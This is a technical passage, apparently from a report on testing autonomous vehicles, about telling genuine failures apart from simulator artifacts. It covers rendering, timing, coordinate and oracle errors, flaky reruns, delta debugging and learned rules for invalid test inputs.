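Rendering faults affect simulated cameras. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues rebuilt a Dutch traffic intersection in a game engine. They work at TNO, a Dutch research institute with a defence division, but studied civilian traffic. They ran the same two object detectors on real and simulated images and scored them from 0 to 1. The smaller detector scored 0.67 by day and 0.64 by night on real images, but 0.55 and 0.36 on simulated ones.

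A failure search in that simulator would find many night-time failures and suggest that the detector works poorly in the dark, though darkness barely affected it at the real intersection. The simulator also missed a real weakness. Rain at night cut the detector's score from 0.64 to 0.53 at the real intersection but did not lower it in simulation. The exact figures are uncertain because the real data came from one camera position, with only 60 labelled frames per condition. But a check of that size is feasible for a test team and would have revealed the problem with the simulated nights.

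When a vehicle stops for an obstacle that isn't there, the failure may look like a simulated sensor fault but be a genuine bug in the driving software. In one *DriveFuzz* case, Autoware stopped at the bottom of a steep slope and would not move because it had detected a massive object ahead. The car was still pointing downhill where the road levelled out, so its lidar beams hit the road in front of it, and Autoware treated those returns as an obstacle. Autoware's developers confirmed the bug. Testers can tell such a bug from a sensor fault by drawing the lidar points over the simulated scene. In this case the points lie on the road surface, whereas points in empty air would indicate a fault in the sensor model.

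### Timing, messages and coordinates

The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 lists two integration problems among the technical challenges for simulation. Some decision software is optimized to run only in real time, so faster simulation may be less realistic. Platforms such as Unity and Unreal Engine also handle rotations differently. The guidebook gives no worked example of either problem, but simple arithmetic shows how they could cause a collision.

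Suppose the supply vehicle's planner needs 80 milliseconds to react to a pedestrian. In real time, the vehicle moves 0.9 metres before the planner responds. If the simulator runs at four times real time and does not wait for the planner, 320 milliseconds of simulated time pass and the vehicle moves 3.6 metres. In the log, the delay between each measurement and the resulting command then grows with the speed of the simulation. Running the scenario once in real time is enough to test this explanation.

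*DriveFuzz* avoided the problem by running the driving software on the simulator's clock, so the software waits whenever the simulator falls behind. Some setups also pause the simulated world until the planner returns a result. Pausing the world removes the false failures but can hide real ones, because a planner that needs 300 milliseconds on the vehicle's own computer will seem to respond instantly.

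Speeding up a simulation can also make its physics unstable. One developer told Afzal and colleagues that it was difficult to speed up a simulation "without breaking the stability of the physics engine". Four others named software stability and timing as obstacles to automated testing, but none of their published answers links a particular failed run to a timing fault.

A lost message has much the same effect as a late one. If three pedestrian positions in a row never arrive, the planner acts on old data, and the log shows a gap in the sequence numbers or the same measurement repeated. Real vehicles lose messages too, so the tester has to find out whether the loss occurred between two of the vehicle's own computers, on a link that exists in service, or between the simulator and the autonomy software, on a link that doesn't.

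False failures can also occur when the simulator misapplies the driving software's commands. In another *DriveFuzz* run, Autoware's car turned left too gently at an intersection, kept accelerating and hit a building. The logged commands showed that Autoware had steered further and further left as the car left its path, but CARLA had not applied the commands properly. Plotting the commanded steering against the simulated response makes this fault obvious. *DriveFuzz* adds that a mechanical fault in a real car could have a similar effect, so the run might still be a useful test of how Autoware handles broken steering.

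Coordinate errors range from obvious to subtle. Unity measures height along the *y* axis and Unreal along the *z* axis, and a programmer who reverses a sign while converting between them can turn every left turn into a right turn, which testers will notice on the first day. Applying rotations in the wrong order is harder to spot, because on flat ground the vehicle's pitch and roll are both zero and the order makes no difference. On a hillside where both are 20 degrees, reversing their order produces an error of about 7 degrees, mostly in heading. A rock 30 metres ahead then appears 3.6 metres to one side of its true position, and the vehicle may steer into it.

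A test team could run hundreds of road scenarios without seeing this error, then get a cluster of failures as soon as the search moves to rough terrain. When the error is present, a fixed object's mapped position changes as the vehicle tilts. A team that misses this sign could easily conclude that the planner handles hills badly. To check for the error, the tester can place the vehicle near a single post, turn and tilt the vehicle through known angles, and see whether the post's measured position stays constant.

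### Scenario generators and scripted actors

A generator that places objects at random will sometimes put one inside another. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that starts partly embedded in rigid ground, and they avoided such states by making small, checked changes to a valid state. Fokkinga and colleagues discarded simulated vehicles that had too little room in front or behind. In the log, an actor that starts inside another object is in contact at the first time step, before the system under test has issued any command. An overlap check before the run is sufficient for this fault, so it doesn't require the programs that some research teams train to recognize invalid inputs.

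Map errors can also cause false failures. One CARLA map listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as an open lane. In some *DriveFuzz* scenarios, the car got stuck there because its planned route, recorded in the log, ran through the tanks.

Other vehicles in the simulation can cause false failures when they replay a recording. A replayed vehicle repeats the path and speed that a real driver chose in response to the original traffic. If the system under test drives more slowly than the car that made the recording, the vehicle behind runs into it because it can't react by braking.

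*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It ran four planners for civilian cars through 656 episodes with replayed traffic, and through the same episodes with reactive traffic, which brakes when something blocks its way. With replayed traffic, 195 episodes contained a collision that was not the planner's fault, compared with 9 with reactive traffic. Of the replay collisions that were not the planner's fault, 98% were rear-end collisions, and only 6% came after the planner had braked hard.

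They also conclude that replay undercounts the collisions that the planner does cause, but their evidence for this is weaker. Such collisions rose from 113 to 139 with reactive traffic, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. They also have not tested whether their reactive traffic behaves like real drivers, who sometimes fail to brake. This gap is important for a military convoy. If the truck behind the supply vehicle has a tired driver on a dusty road, a rear-end collision after an unexpected stop may be a genuine failure, even though a replayed truck would cause the same collision only because it cannot react.

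Simulated pedestrians can also cause false failures. Li and colleagues found that a scripted pedestrian triggered by the vehicle's approach stepped out even when the vehicle was on a parallel road. Pedestrians based on two standard models of crowd movement reacted to traffic but still collided with the vehicle in 10% and 23% of the interactions tested. Replacing a script with a reactive model therefore changes the artifacts but may not remove them. A tester can expose a bad trigger by placing the vehicle where it should not affect the pedestrian and checking whether the pedestrian still moves.

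### Oracles

Even when the simulated motion is correct, the oracle can mislabel it. Many oracles represent each object as a box, because testing boxes for overlap is fast. In the crudest version, the sides of the box stay parallel to the map's axes. A vehicle 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, parked at 45 degrees to those axes, gets a square box whose corners extend 2.5 metres beyond the vehicle's sides. A pedestrian could walk past at a safe distance and still count as hit. The log would show overlapping boxes but no contact force or change in speed.

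Collision checks can also produce false failures by ignoring height. *RECAST* (2026), a civilian driving simulator, counts a collision when two vehicles' bounding boxes overlap as seen from above. This rule is reasonable on an ordinary street, but a team that reused it for a small drone would record a crash every time the drone flew over a truck.

The published evidence on CARLA's own collision detector concerns missed collisions rather than false ones. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) searched for collisions that the detector failed to report, using box overlap as the reference. In one case, the corner of a car hit the rear wheel of a bicycle and knocked the bicycle over, but neither object registered a collision. CARLA's developers confirmed all the cases. A team that replaces crude boxes with the simulator's contact detector may therefore exchange false failures for missed ones,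 so it is safer to record the results of both methods and examine the runs where they disagree.

Rounding can cause false failures near a threshold. If a rule requires a gap of more than 2 metres and the simulator rounds positions to one decimal place, it can record a true gap of 2.08 metres as 2.0 and fail the run. Searches for the boundary between passing and failing will return many such runs. Any candidate failure with a margin smaller than the rounding unit needs to be recalculated from unrounded positions.

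For perception software, the oracle depends on the labels. Fokkinga and colleagues also compared a real recording of a crowded street with a simulated copy. In the real recording, a detector missed 345 of the 2,898 vehicles that human annotators had marked. In the simulated copy, the same detector missed 1,681 of the 5,327 vehicles that the simulator had labelled automatically. Many of the additional misses were cars so well hidden behind others that a person could hardly see them, so an oracle that counts them as failures sets a standard that a human driver could not meet.

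### Learned simulators

Many newer simulators use neural networks to generate simulated sensor data. In neural rendering, a program reconstructs a real place from recorded images and draws it from new viewpoints. One common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the place as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. The result can be better than ordinary graphics. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reports that civilian driving software behaved more like it did in the real reference runs with images made this way than with CARLA's standard ones.

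Image quality falls as the vehicle leaves the recorded path. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a related method that shifts recorded images to a new viewpoint. Wrong depth estimates, areas the original camera could not see, and night-time lighting produce visible errors, which typically limit the method to shifts of less than 4 metres. Failure search makes this worse because it looks for conditions in which the vehicle swerves or leaves its lane, which have the least recorded data.

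Rendering errors can then compound. If a badly drawn truck makes the planner steer slightly wrong, the next view lies further from the recording and looks even worse. *RECAST* tested one planner with several ways of drawing the other vehicle and got different driving outcomes. Inserted objects also frequently clash with the reconstructed background, according to *SPVC* (2026). A military team that adds an enemy vehicle to a reconstructed village would face the same problem, and the detector might miss the vehicle because of how the program had drawn it.

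The AETHER simulator marks each time step as trusted or untrusted. To set the limits for a trusted step, Li and colleagues measured how far a car could move sideways from the recorded path before its object detection became noticeably worse. The limit was 3 metres for one planner and 2 metres for another, and the heading also had to stay within 10 degrees of the recording. With reactive traffic, 64% of the collisions that were the planner's fault happened in a trusted step. For the planner with the 2-metre limit, the figure was 51%, so the images may have been to blame for nearly half of those collisions.

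In a trusted step, detection is almost as good as in images rendered on the recorded path, but detection in those images is already worse than in real ones. One planner's detection score was 0.380 on real images and 0.265 on AETHER's images of the same path. A collision in a trusted step is therefore better evidence against the planner than one in an untrusted step, but the rendering could still have caused it.

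World models go further than neural rendering. They are networks that take recent images and the system's next action and generate the images that follow. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports that, away from the recorded path, its generated driving video stayed realistic while a reconstruction deteriorated quickly. But many world models keep no explicit list of objects, so realistic video can still show the wrong events, such as an object vanishing or moving without being touched.

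*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether world models reproduce the way robots fail. In the main experiment, five control programs for a two-armed robot performed 20 tasks in a conventional simulator and in seven world models. Failures were classed as planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, or execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The rates of these errors in the world models differed from those in the conventional simulator by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. A second run of the conventional simulator differed from the first by 6.1 points.

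Some failures also appeared at a different step of the task than in the reference runs. For one control program that had to arrange blocks by size, 66% of the reference runs failed while grasping the small block and 16% while placing it. In a world model called DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer working from the DreamDojo videos would spend time on placement instead of grasping.

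The world models were weakest near the boundary between success and failure, where failure search operates. Zhang and colleagues selected 60 pairs of similar scenes with sharply different reference success rates, and the models understated the difference in 95% of the comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the reference success rate from 100% to zero, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement. A boundary search in such a model could miss the boundary. The reference was itself a simulator, so these figures measure disagreement between simulators rather than how far the models differ from reality.

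Other results look much better. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six robot control programs. *ProWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 for three programs on four tasks, after training its model on simulated failures because world models tend to falsely predict successful interactions. These correlations show that a world model can rank control programs by overall success, but not that it can show how a program fails. In WorldFailBench, the model with the highest success-rate correlation, 0.597, had a correlation of only 0.052 for the stage at which failures occurred.

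Two further problems make a single generated failure hard to trust. First, small inconsistencies accumulate as the system reacts to its own generated images, and *SC3-Eval* (2026) describes runs that drift into a different type of outcome from the real one. Second, the oracle is often another neural network that scores the video. In *RoboWorld* (2026), one such network gave full or nearly full marks to runs in which the scene had hardly changed. For now, a world model is more useful for suggesting scenarios than for establishing that a system fails in them.

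### Signatures and checks

| Source of the artifact | Signature in the log | Quickest discriminating check |
|---|---|---|
| Time step too long for the contact | Bodies overlap, then speed jumps within one step | Halve the time step |
| Impulses applied twice | Total momentum jumps when several objects touch at once | Move one object slightly so that the contacts do not coincide |
| Wrong friction or aerodynamics | Smooth motion, but the same wrong deceleration or turn rate in every run | Compare one manoeuvre with range data |
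| Noise without memory | Measured positions jump around the true one at every step | Compare the correlation of successive errors with recorded data |
| Missing or invented sensor returns | An object in plain view returns nothing, or points hang in empty air | Draw the returns over the simulated scene |
| Unrealistic images | Detection drops sharply when only the lighting or weather changes | Run the detector on a few dozen real images from those conditions |
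| Software too slow for the simulation speed | The delay between measurement and command grows with simulation speed | Run once in real time |
| Lost messages | Gaps in sequence numbers, or repeated measurements | Find out whether the failed link exists on the real vehicle |
| Commands not applied | Commanded and simulated steering diverge | Plot one against the other |
| Wrong rotation convention | A fixed object moves on the map when the vehicle turns or tilts | Turn and tilt the vehicle near a single post |
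| Objects placed in collision | Contact at the first time step | Check for overlaps before the run |
| Replayed traffic | A vehicle follows its recording exactly and hits the system from behind | Let the other vehicle brake |
| Badly triggered pedestrian | The pedestrian moves when the vehicle poses no threat | Move the vehicle to a parallel road |
| Oversized collision boxes | Boxes overlap without contact force or change in speed | Recalculate the distance from the objects' true shapes |
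| Rounding at a threshold | The margin is smaller than the rounding unit | Recalculate from unrounded positions |
| Neural rendering far from the recording | Large offset or heading difference before the failure | Compare the position with the range in which detection remains reliable |
| World-model invention | Objects appear, vanish or move without contact | Step through the frames before the failure and count the objects |

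## Re-running and simplifying a candidate failure

The easiest way to check a candidate failure is to run the same case again. If the supply vehicle hit the pedestrian, the tester reloads the scenario with the same software and disturbances and sees whether the collision recurs. Sometimes it doesn't, even though the inputs are unchanged. Such flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others, are common enough in simulated driving that one rerun without a collision gives the tester very little reason to dismiss the failure.

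### Where the randomness comes from

Results can vary because of the simulator, the autonomy software, or the timing between them.

*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) distinguishes deliberate from accidental randomness in simulators. Deliberate randomness, such as a simulated driver picking between manoeuvres at random, represents real variation, and the tester can repeat the driver's choices by fixing the random seed. Accidental randomness often comes from the underlying game engine. Tasks that run in parallel may finish in a different order each time, and floating-point sums depend slightly on the order in which the numbers are added.

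Randomness in the autonomy software can cause genuine failures, because it is also present in the deployed system. Some planners use randomized optimization, and some neural-network controllers turn random noise into actions. If a planner's random choices cause a collision in one simulated run out of ten, and the rest of the simulation is right, the real vehicle has the same weakness.

A failure that depends on timing may be genuine or a simulator artifact. A neural network takes longer to process an image when its computer is busy, so the simulated vehicle acts on slightly older information. Real vehicles have such delays too, but their hardware and computing loads differ from the simulator's, so the tester has to compare the delays in the log with delays measured on the vehicle's own computer.

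Unintended randomness in a simulator can still expose a real weakness. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) shows two realistic-looking runs of one CARLA scenario in which the car misses a bicycle in the first run and hits it in the second. If a difference of a few centimetres decided the outcome, the simulator introduced it, but real traffic varies by more than that, so a real car might also hit the bicycle sometimes. In another of the paper's scenarios, one run was normal, but in a later one the car veered off the road, entered a parking lot and crashed into a building, which looks much more like an artifact.

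A tester can compare two runs step by step to find where they diverge. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, recorded what the driving software observed and commanded at each step. If the first difference is in an observation, the simulator caused the divergence, whereas matching observations followed by different commands mean the driving software caused it. All 220 of their CARLA scenarios diverged, and in 217 the first difference came within the first three observations, which suggests a problem in how the simulator sets up a scenario. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, 9 of them because of the driving software.

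The method needs two precautions. Osikowicz and colleagues measured similarity by the angle between two lists of numbers, which ignores how large the numbers are, so half throttle and full throttle would count as identical if the car was neither braking nor steering. Comparing the raw numbers avoids this. The method also assumes that the simulator waits for the software at every step. If it doesn't, the same image could arrive late and change the command, and the tester would blame the software for a timing fault, so the log also needs to include arrival times.

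### Measured rates of flakiness

In a 2025 study, Osikowicz and colleagues split 25 routes from a standard CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each one ten times with the same driving software. They called a scenario potentially flaky if the number of violations of any safety requirement differed between runs, and 40 of the 128 (31.3%) were. Their follow-up study used a newer version of CARLA and 220 shorter scenarios, each built around one dangerous event, and found 96 (43.6%) to be flaky. In the MetaDrive simulator, they found no flaky scenarios out of 200 in the first study and 3 out of 1,000 in the second.

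These percentages include scenarios that fail every time but with a different number of collisions, such as one in some runs and two in others, so they don't measure the share of tests that switch between pass and fail. In the flakiest scenario of the 2025 study, the car drove through a street barrier in all ten runs because of a bug. Only the collision count changed, ranging from zero to five, so the fault was in the oracle. Ten runs are also too few to catch every flaky scenario. If a second outcome occurs in 10% of runs, ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time.

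Amini and colleagues repeated tests on five combinations of simulator and driving software, using CARLA and BeamNG. Across the combinations, 1% to 74% of tests both passed and failed when repeated, and the safety margin varied notably in 4% to 68% of tests. The set-up that checked only lane keeping had the lowest rate of flaky tests.

Amini and colleagues note that Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, discarded flaky tests to avoid inaccurate results. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to train a program to predict which tests a simulated car will fail. But a safety team that did the same could discard genuine failures, because scenarios near the boundary between passing and failing are especially likely to be flaky.

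There is less evidence from outside civilian driving. *Automated Testing of Robotic and Cyberphysical Systems* (Afzal, 2021), a thesis partly funded by US military research agencies, also reports a high rate of non-determinism, based on running 16 scenarios 20 times each with a small simulated robot. Because these rates vary so much, a military team has to measure the rate in its own simulator. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours if each run lasts five minutes.

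Flakiness also affects how many failures a search finds. Amini and colleagues compared a random search that ran each scenario once with one that ran it several times and kept the worst margin. Repeating the runs uncovered 12 to 888 more failures, depending on the set-up. But keeping the worst result also selects for simulator errors that make the margin look worse, so some of the extra candidates may be artifacts.

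Classifiers trained to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky, meaning that its result varies between runs, could reduce the number of reruns. On three set-ups, such classifiers reached F1 scores of 85%, 82% and 96%, clearly better than a simple method that needed at least two runs. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the flaky tests and raises few false alarms. A test team could use such a classifier to choose which candidates to rerun many times, but a prediction that the result will vary is not evidence that the failure is an artifact.

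### How many reruns are enough

If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* reruns all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A failure that occurs in 10% of runs has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of not appearing in five reruns, so a team that dismisses every candidate that does not reappear in five reruns would dismiss most such failures. It takes 29 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

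| Failure rate | Chance that 5 reruns miss it | Chance that 10 reruns miss it | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

The same formula limits what a team can conclude from clean reruns. After five clean reruns, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 29, it could still be nearly 10%, which is far too high for most military uses. At that rate, a supply vehicle that met the situation twice a week would hit about ten people a year.

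The run that the search returned should not count towards the estimated failure rate, because the search selected it for failing. If 1,000 scenarios each fail in 1% of runs, a search that runs each one once will return about ten candidates, and each will fail in only 1% of re-runs.

Non-reproduction is therefore weak evidence of an artifact. It shows that the failure is infrequent, which points to an artifact only if artifacts recur less often than genuine failures. Suppose genuine failures recur in 10% of runs and artifacts in 1%. A team that starts with even odds on a candidate and then sees five clean reruns should lower its probability of a genuine failure only from 50% to 38%. A failure that recurs in every run is not necessarily genuine either, because many artifacts are perfectly repeatable. If the simulated tyres have too little grip, for example, the vehicle may hit the same pedestrian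 every time.

All of this assumes that runs are independent, and often they aren't. In ordinary software, *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that 75% of flaky tests fail in clusters averaging 13.5 tests, which suggests that many share a cause. If a collision happens only when the test computer is overloaded, 29 overnight reruns on an idle machine will probably all miss it. Spreading the reruns over different machines and loads helps.

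With a fixed seed, a fully deterministic simulator repeats the failure every time, so a hundred identical runs contain no more information than one. Exact repetition is useful for debugging, but to estimate how often the failure occurs, the tester has to change the seed.

### Delta debugging

A scenario that comes out of a search usually contains many things that have nothing to do with the failure. Delta debugging, an algorithm by Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt, removes them automatically:

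1. Split the scenario into parts, and run each part alone and the scenario without each part.
2. If a smaller version still fails, continue with that version.
3. If none does, split the scenario more finely and try again.
4. Stop when removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear.

The village scenario might begin with two pedestrians, a cyclist, a dog, three parked trucks, fog and wet gravel, and be reduced to one pedestrian, one truck and the gravel. The tester can then check how late the vehicle sees someone behind a truck and how the simulator models gravel. An even smaller scenario may exist, since removing two elements together might preserve the failure even if removing either one alone does not.

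The original algorithm runs each simplified scenario only once, which doesn't work for flaky failures. If the collision occurs in 10% of runs with or without the dog, then nine times out of ten it won't occur in the single run without the dog, and the algorithm will wrongly keep the dog as a necessary condition.

Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, replace the single run with a statistical comparison. They run the original input repeatedly, normally 30 times, group the failures by type, and take the most common type as the target. Then they cut everything after the failure and start the scenario later and later, running each shortened version 30 times. A shortened version has to meet two conditions:

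- The odds of the target failure in the original must be no more than 1.68 times the odds in the shortened version. If the original failed in 15 of 30 runs, the shortened one has to fail in at least 12.
- A statistical test, the Mann-Whitney U test, must find no significant difference in the measured features of the failures.

The second condition does little to stop the algorithm from swapping one failure for another when the original failure is rare. If the original failed in 3 of 30 runs and the shortened version in 2, the test compares three values with two, too few for it ever to find a significant difference. Only the grouping by type then prevents a swap. Valle and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weak when few runs fail.

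Thirty runs per step is also slow, so they developed a faster version that provisionally accepts a reduction after one run that resembles the original failure. It does the 30 runs later and, if they don't confirm the reduction, goes back to an earlier version of the scenario. Another refinement starts the shortened scenario from a stable moment, such as when all the elevators in a building are stationary.

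They tried the method on three systems. The first was software from the company Orona that assigns elevators to passengers, tested on six full days of traffic with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers each. The second was a small wheeled robot, the Leo Rover, which had to stay on simulated copies of three Formula 1 circuits. The third was a robot arm controlled by a neural network that follows written instructions.

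With 30 repeats, the refined method cut the time needed to reach the failure by an average of 83% to 96% for the elevators and 60% to 84% for the rover. The shortened inputs reproduced the target failure in 95% to 100% of elevator runs and 93% to 100% of rover runs. Each reduction took about two to four hours for the elevators and three to seven for the rover. Using fewer repeats saved time but could give worse results. On one circuit, inputs shortened using 10 repeats reproduced the failure in 56% of runs, compared with 100% for those shortened using 30. For the three longest robot-arm tasks, every reduction reached the shortest length allowed, and the shortened inputs reproduced the failure in an average of 75% to 99% of runs.

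Valle and colleagues report that the shortened inputs reproduced the failure more often than the originals did, and suggest that this is because a shorter run has less time to accumulate random differences. The simulator cannot be the only source of those differences, because the elevator simulator is deterministic and all the randomness in that case came from Orona's software. A higher failure rate would greatly help triage. If a reduction raises the rate from 10% to 80%, two reruns are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, instead of 29.

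There are other possible explanations. The acceptance rule limits how far the failure rate may fall but not how far it may rise, so it tends to select versions that fail more often. Starting the run late can also make the task unrealistically hard. If a shortened run starts with the supply vehicle 20 metres from the pedestrian at full speed, its tracker has no earlier measurements, and the vehicle may fail for that reason alone. A tester can guard against this by restoring the software's internal state at the new starting point or by letting the vehicle drive normally for a few seconds first.

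The same idea works on the disturbances that a search injects. The tester can set the sensor errors to zero in half of the time steps and check whether the vehicle still hits the pedestrian. In the crosswalk test's scoring, a 50-step collision with very unusual disturbances throughout has a penalty of about 120 points. If the collision still happens with no disturbance in half of those steps, the penalty falls to 60, and the tester has found a much more likely version of the same failure. But a reduction shows only which conditions are necessary for the failure in the simulator. If the remaining cause is a fault in the simulated gravel, even the shortest scenario will be an artifact.

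### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test changes something slightly and checks whether the failure still occurs. Some tests change only the calculation, such as the time step or the solver (the numerical method that computes motion and contact forces). These settings have no real-world counterpart, so a failure that occurs at only one setting is suspect. Moving the whole scene a kilometre east should also make no difference, but many simulators store positions as 32-bit numbers. At 10 kilometres from the map's origin, these numbers are about a millimetre apart, which can be enough to change how a wheel meets a kerb.

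Other changes, such as to the vehicle's starting position or the pedestrian's speed, could also occur in the real world. The tester makes these to find out how much of the realistic range leads to failure. A new seed changes whatever the simulator draws at random, including traffic and sensor noise. If the search chose seeds instead of disturbances, as it did for ACAS X, a new seed would produce a different encounter, so the tester has to save and replay the disturbances themselves.

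A genuine failure may also occur only within a narrow range of conditions. Suppose that the supply vehicle hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a truck, but only if the vehicle starts between 41.30 and 41.50 metres from the crossing. The simulator uses a time step of 0.05 seconds, in which the vehicle travels 56 centimetres. Halving the step changes when the vehicle brakes, so the collision now occurs only if it starts between 41.55 and 41.75 metres away. A tester who repeats only the original run, from 41.40 metres, with the shorter step will see no collision and may wrongly conclude that the time step caused the original one.

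Searching the neighbourhood again after each change is safer. Trying every start position from 40.5 to 42.5 metres at intervals of 5 centimetres takes 41 runs and would find the band in its new place. The tester can then halve the time step again. If the band moves less each time and stays about 20 centimetres wide, the time step did not create the failure. If the band shrinks to 10 centimetres and then to 5, the failure is probably a numerical error that would vanish with an exact calculation.

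A candidate that passes this test can still be an artifact, since a failure caused by a wrong friction value will persist at any time step. A failure also shouldn't be dismissed just because it occurs only in a narrow band of start positions. If start positions in service are spread evenly over 20 metres, a 20-centimetre band will produce collisions in 1% of encounters. An enemy who discovered the band could make such encounters far more common.

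## Diagnosing the scenario and the cause

A candidate failure that recurs and persists at a shorter time step still needs an explanation. The easiest check is whether the situation could occur in reality, which requires only the scenario file and the log. Finding out whether the system could have avoided the failure takes a few extra runs, and finding the component that caused it can take days. It makes sense to work in this order, although a situation that could never occur can still expose a real defect.

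### Possible and impossible situations

Some limits are physical. A pedestrian who walks at 1.5 metres per second and reverses direction within a tenth of a second accelerates at 30 metres per second squared. Friction between shoes and a dry road can exert a sideways force roughly equal to the person's weight, which limits acceleration to about 10 metres per second squared. A short program can check every step of the log against this limit.

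A tester has to limit a simulated vehicle's sideways acceleration as well as its steering angle. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro et al., 2020) simulates cars with the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as two wheels that never slip sideways. With a wheelbase of 3 metres and the wheels turned 30 degrees, a car in this model turns with a radius of 5.2 metres at any speed. At 25 miles per hour, that turn needs a sideways acceleration of 24 metres per second squared, but tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.7 can supply only 6.9. Limiting sideways acceleration to what the tyres can supply rules out turns with a radius under 18 metres at that speed.

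Limits on the starting distance between objects have to account for how the objects got there. A scenario might start with a vehicle travelling at 25 miles per hour, 6 metres behind a stopped truck. Nothing overlaps and nobody is speeding, but the vehicle needs 9.1 metres to brake, and it could have got there only by ignoring the truck for several seconds. Starting the scenario five seconds earlier shows whether the system would ever reach that position.

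A physically possible situation can still involve movements that people rarely make. Testers can fit a probability model to recorded movements and calculate how likely the candidate's movements are under it. Such models are weakest for rare events, and Nishiyama and colleagues caution that collecting data on rare or safety-critical situations may not always be possible. If a team has recorded 1,000 pedestrians and none of them turned back halfway across the road, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a vehicle that passes 50 pedestrians a day would meet one who turns back about once a week. Recordings from a peaceful town also lack examples of people running from gunfire. Testers can therefore give a candidate with a low likelihood lower priority for investigation, but they shouldn't label it invalid for that reason.

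### Learned rules for invalid inputs

Often nobody has written down the conditions that a system needs. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, try to learn these conditions from test results. They call a failure spurious when the input breaks an assumption about the system's environment, so their term covers invalid scenarios and not errors in the simulator. Their method, surrogate-assisted test generation, works as follows:

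1. Generate random tests, add more of whichever outcome is rarer, and run them all on the system.
2. Train seven regression models, called surrogates, to predict the safety margin from the inputs. Keep the one with the smallest average error on tests held back from training.
3. Generate a new test and predict its margin. If the prediction is further from zero than the average error, accept the predicted pass or fail. Otherwise run the system and retrain the surrogates.
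4. When the computing budget runs out, pass all the labelled tests to a program that learns IF–THEN rules.

If a surrogate's average error is 2, a predicted margin of 8 counts as a pass without running the system. With a predicted margin of −1, the true margin could be anywhere from −3 to 1, which includes both failures and passes, so the system has to be run. Surrogates therefore provide many more labelled tests for the same computing time. On 12 fast-running test subjects, only about 1.4% of the labels were wrong.

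The full evaluation covered 16 requirements. Fifteen belong to five control-system models that Lockheed Martin released as a public benchmark, including a guidance algorithm for an air vehicle and the autopilot of a small propeller aircraft. The other belongs to a program that allocates bandwidth in a router. Aircraft control is closer to military work than what most published tests cover, but none of these systems interprets camera or lidar data.

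The rules correctly predicted whether a fresh random test would pass or fail in 83% of cases on average. This figure does not measure how well they identified spurious failures. On average, 72% of the tests they predicted would fail did fail, and they predicted 88% of all failures. With rules learned from random testing alone, 57% of the tests predicted to fail did fail, and the rules predicted 83% of all failures.

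To look for spurious failures, Jodat and colleagues kept only the rules that had no exceptions in the data, and checked them against documents or with an expert. One autopilot requirement is that the aircraft reach its target altitude within 500 seconds. According to one rule, the aircraft fails this requirement if the throttle stays almost closed and the nose points steeply down for the first 300 seconds. The aircraft's handbook tells the pilot to avoid both, so these failures are not evidence of a fault in the autopilot. Using the handbook, Jodat and colleagues confirmed that 47 of the 56 autopilot rules described spurious failures. They could not tell whether the other nine described spurious failures or real faults.

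As those nine rules show, the method cannot distinguish invalid inputs, simulator errors, and defects that always appear under certain conditions. The learning program receives only inputs and outcomes, so all three produce the same kind of rule. For example, the rule for the supply vehicle might be "IF speed is above 20 miles per hour AND the surface is wet gravel THEN FAIL". The vehicle may not be meant to drive that fast on gravel, its planner may fail to slow it down, or the simulated gravel may be too slippery. Checking the vehicle's operating limits can confirm or rule out the first explanation, but testing the last requires measurements on real gravel.

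Later work uses such rules to avoid running the simulator. In *Automated Test Oracles for Flaky Cyber-Physical System Simulators*, Jodat, Gaaloul and colleagues (2025) learn rules that label an input as pass, fail or inconclusive, so only inconclusive tests need to be simulated. *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (Jodat, 2026) calls these rules validators and uses them to filter out tests that break a precondition, exceed the operating limits or are too easy to reveal anything. When the rules had at least 90% confidence, 89% of their verdicts were correct. They gave a verdict on 30% of the tests for collisions with other vehicles and on 80% of the tests for lane keeping in a simpler environment. Human annotators found that 80% of the rules matched technical standards or published results, another 8.7% matched in part, and none contradicted them.

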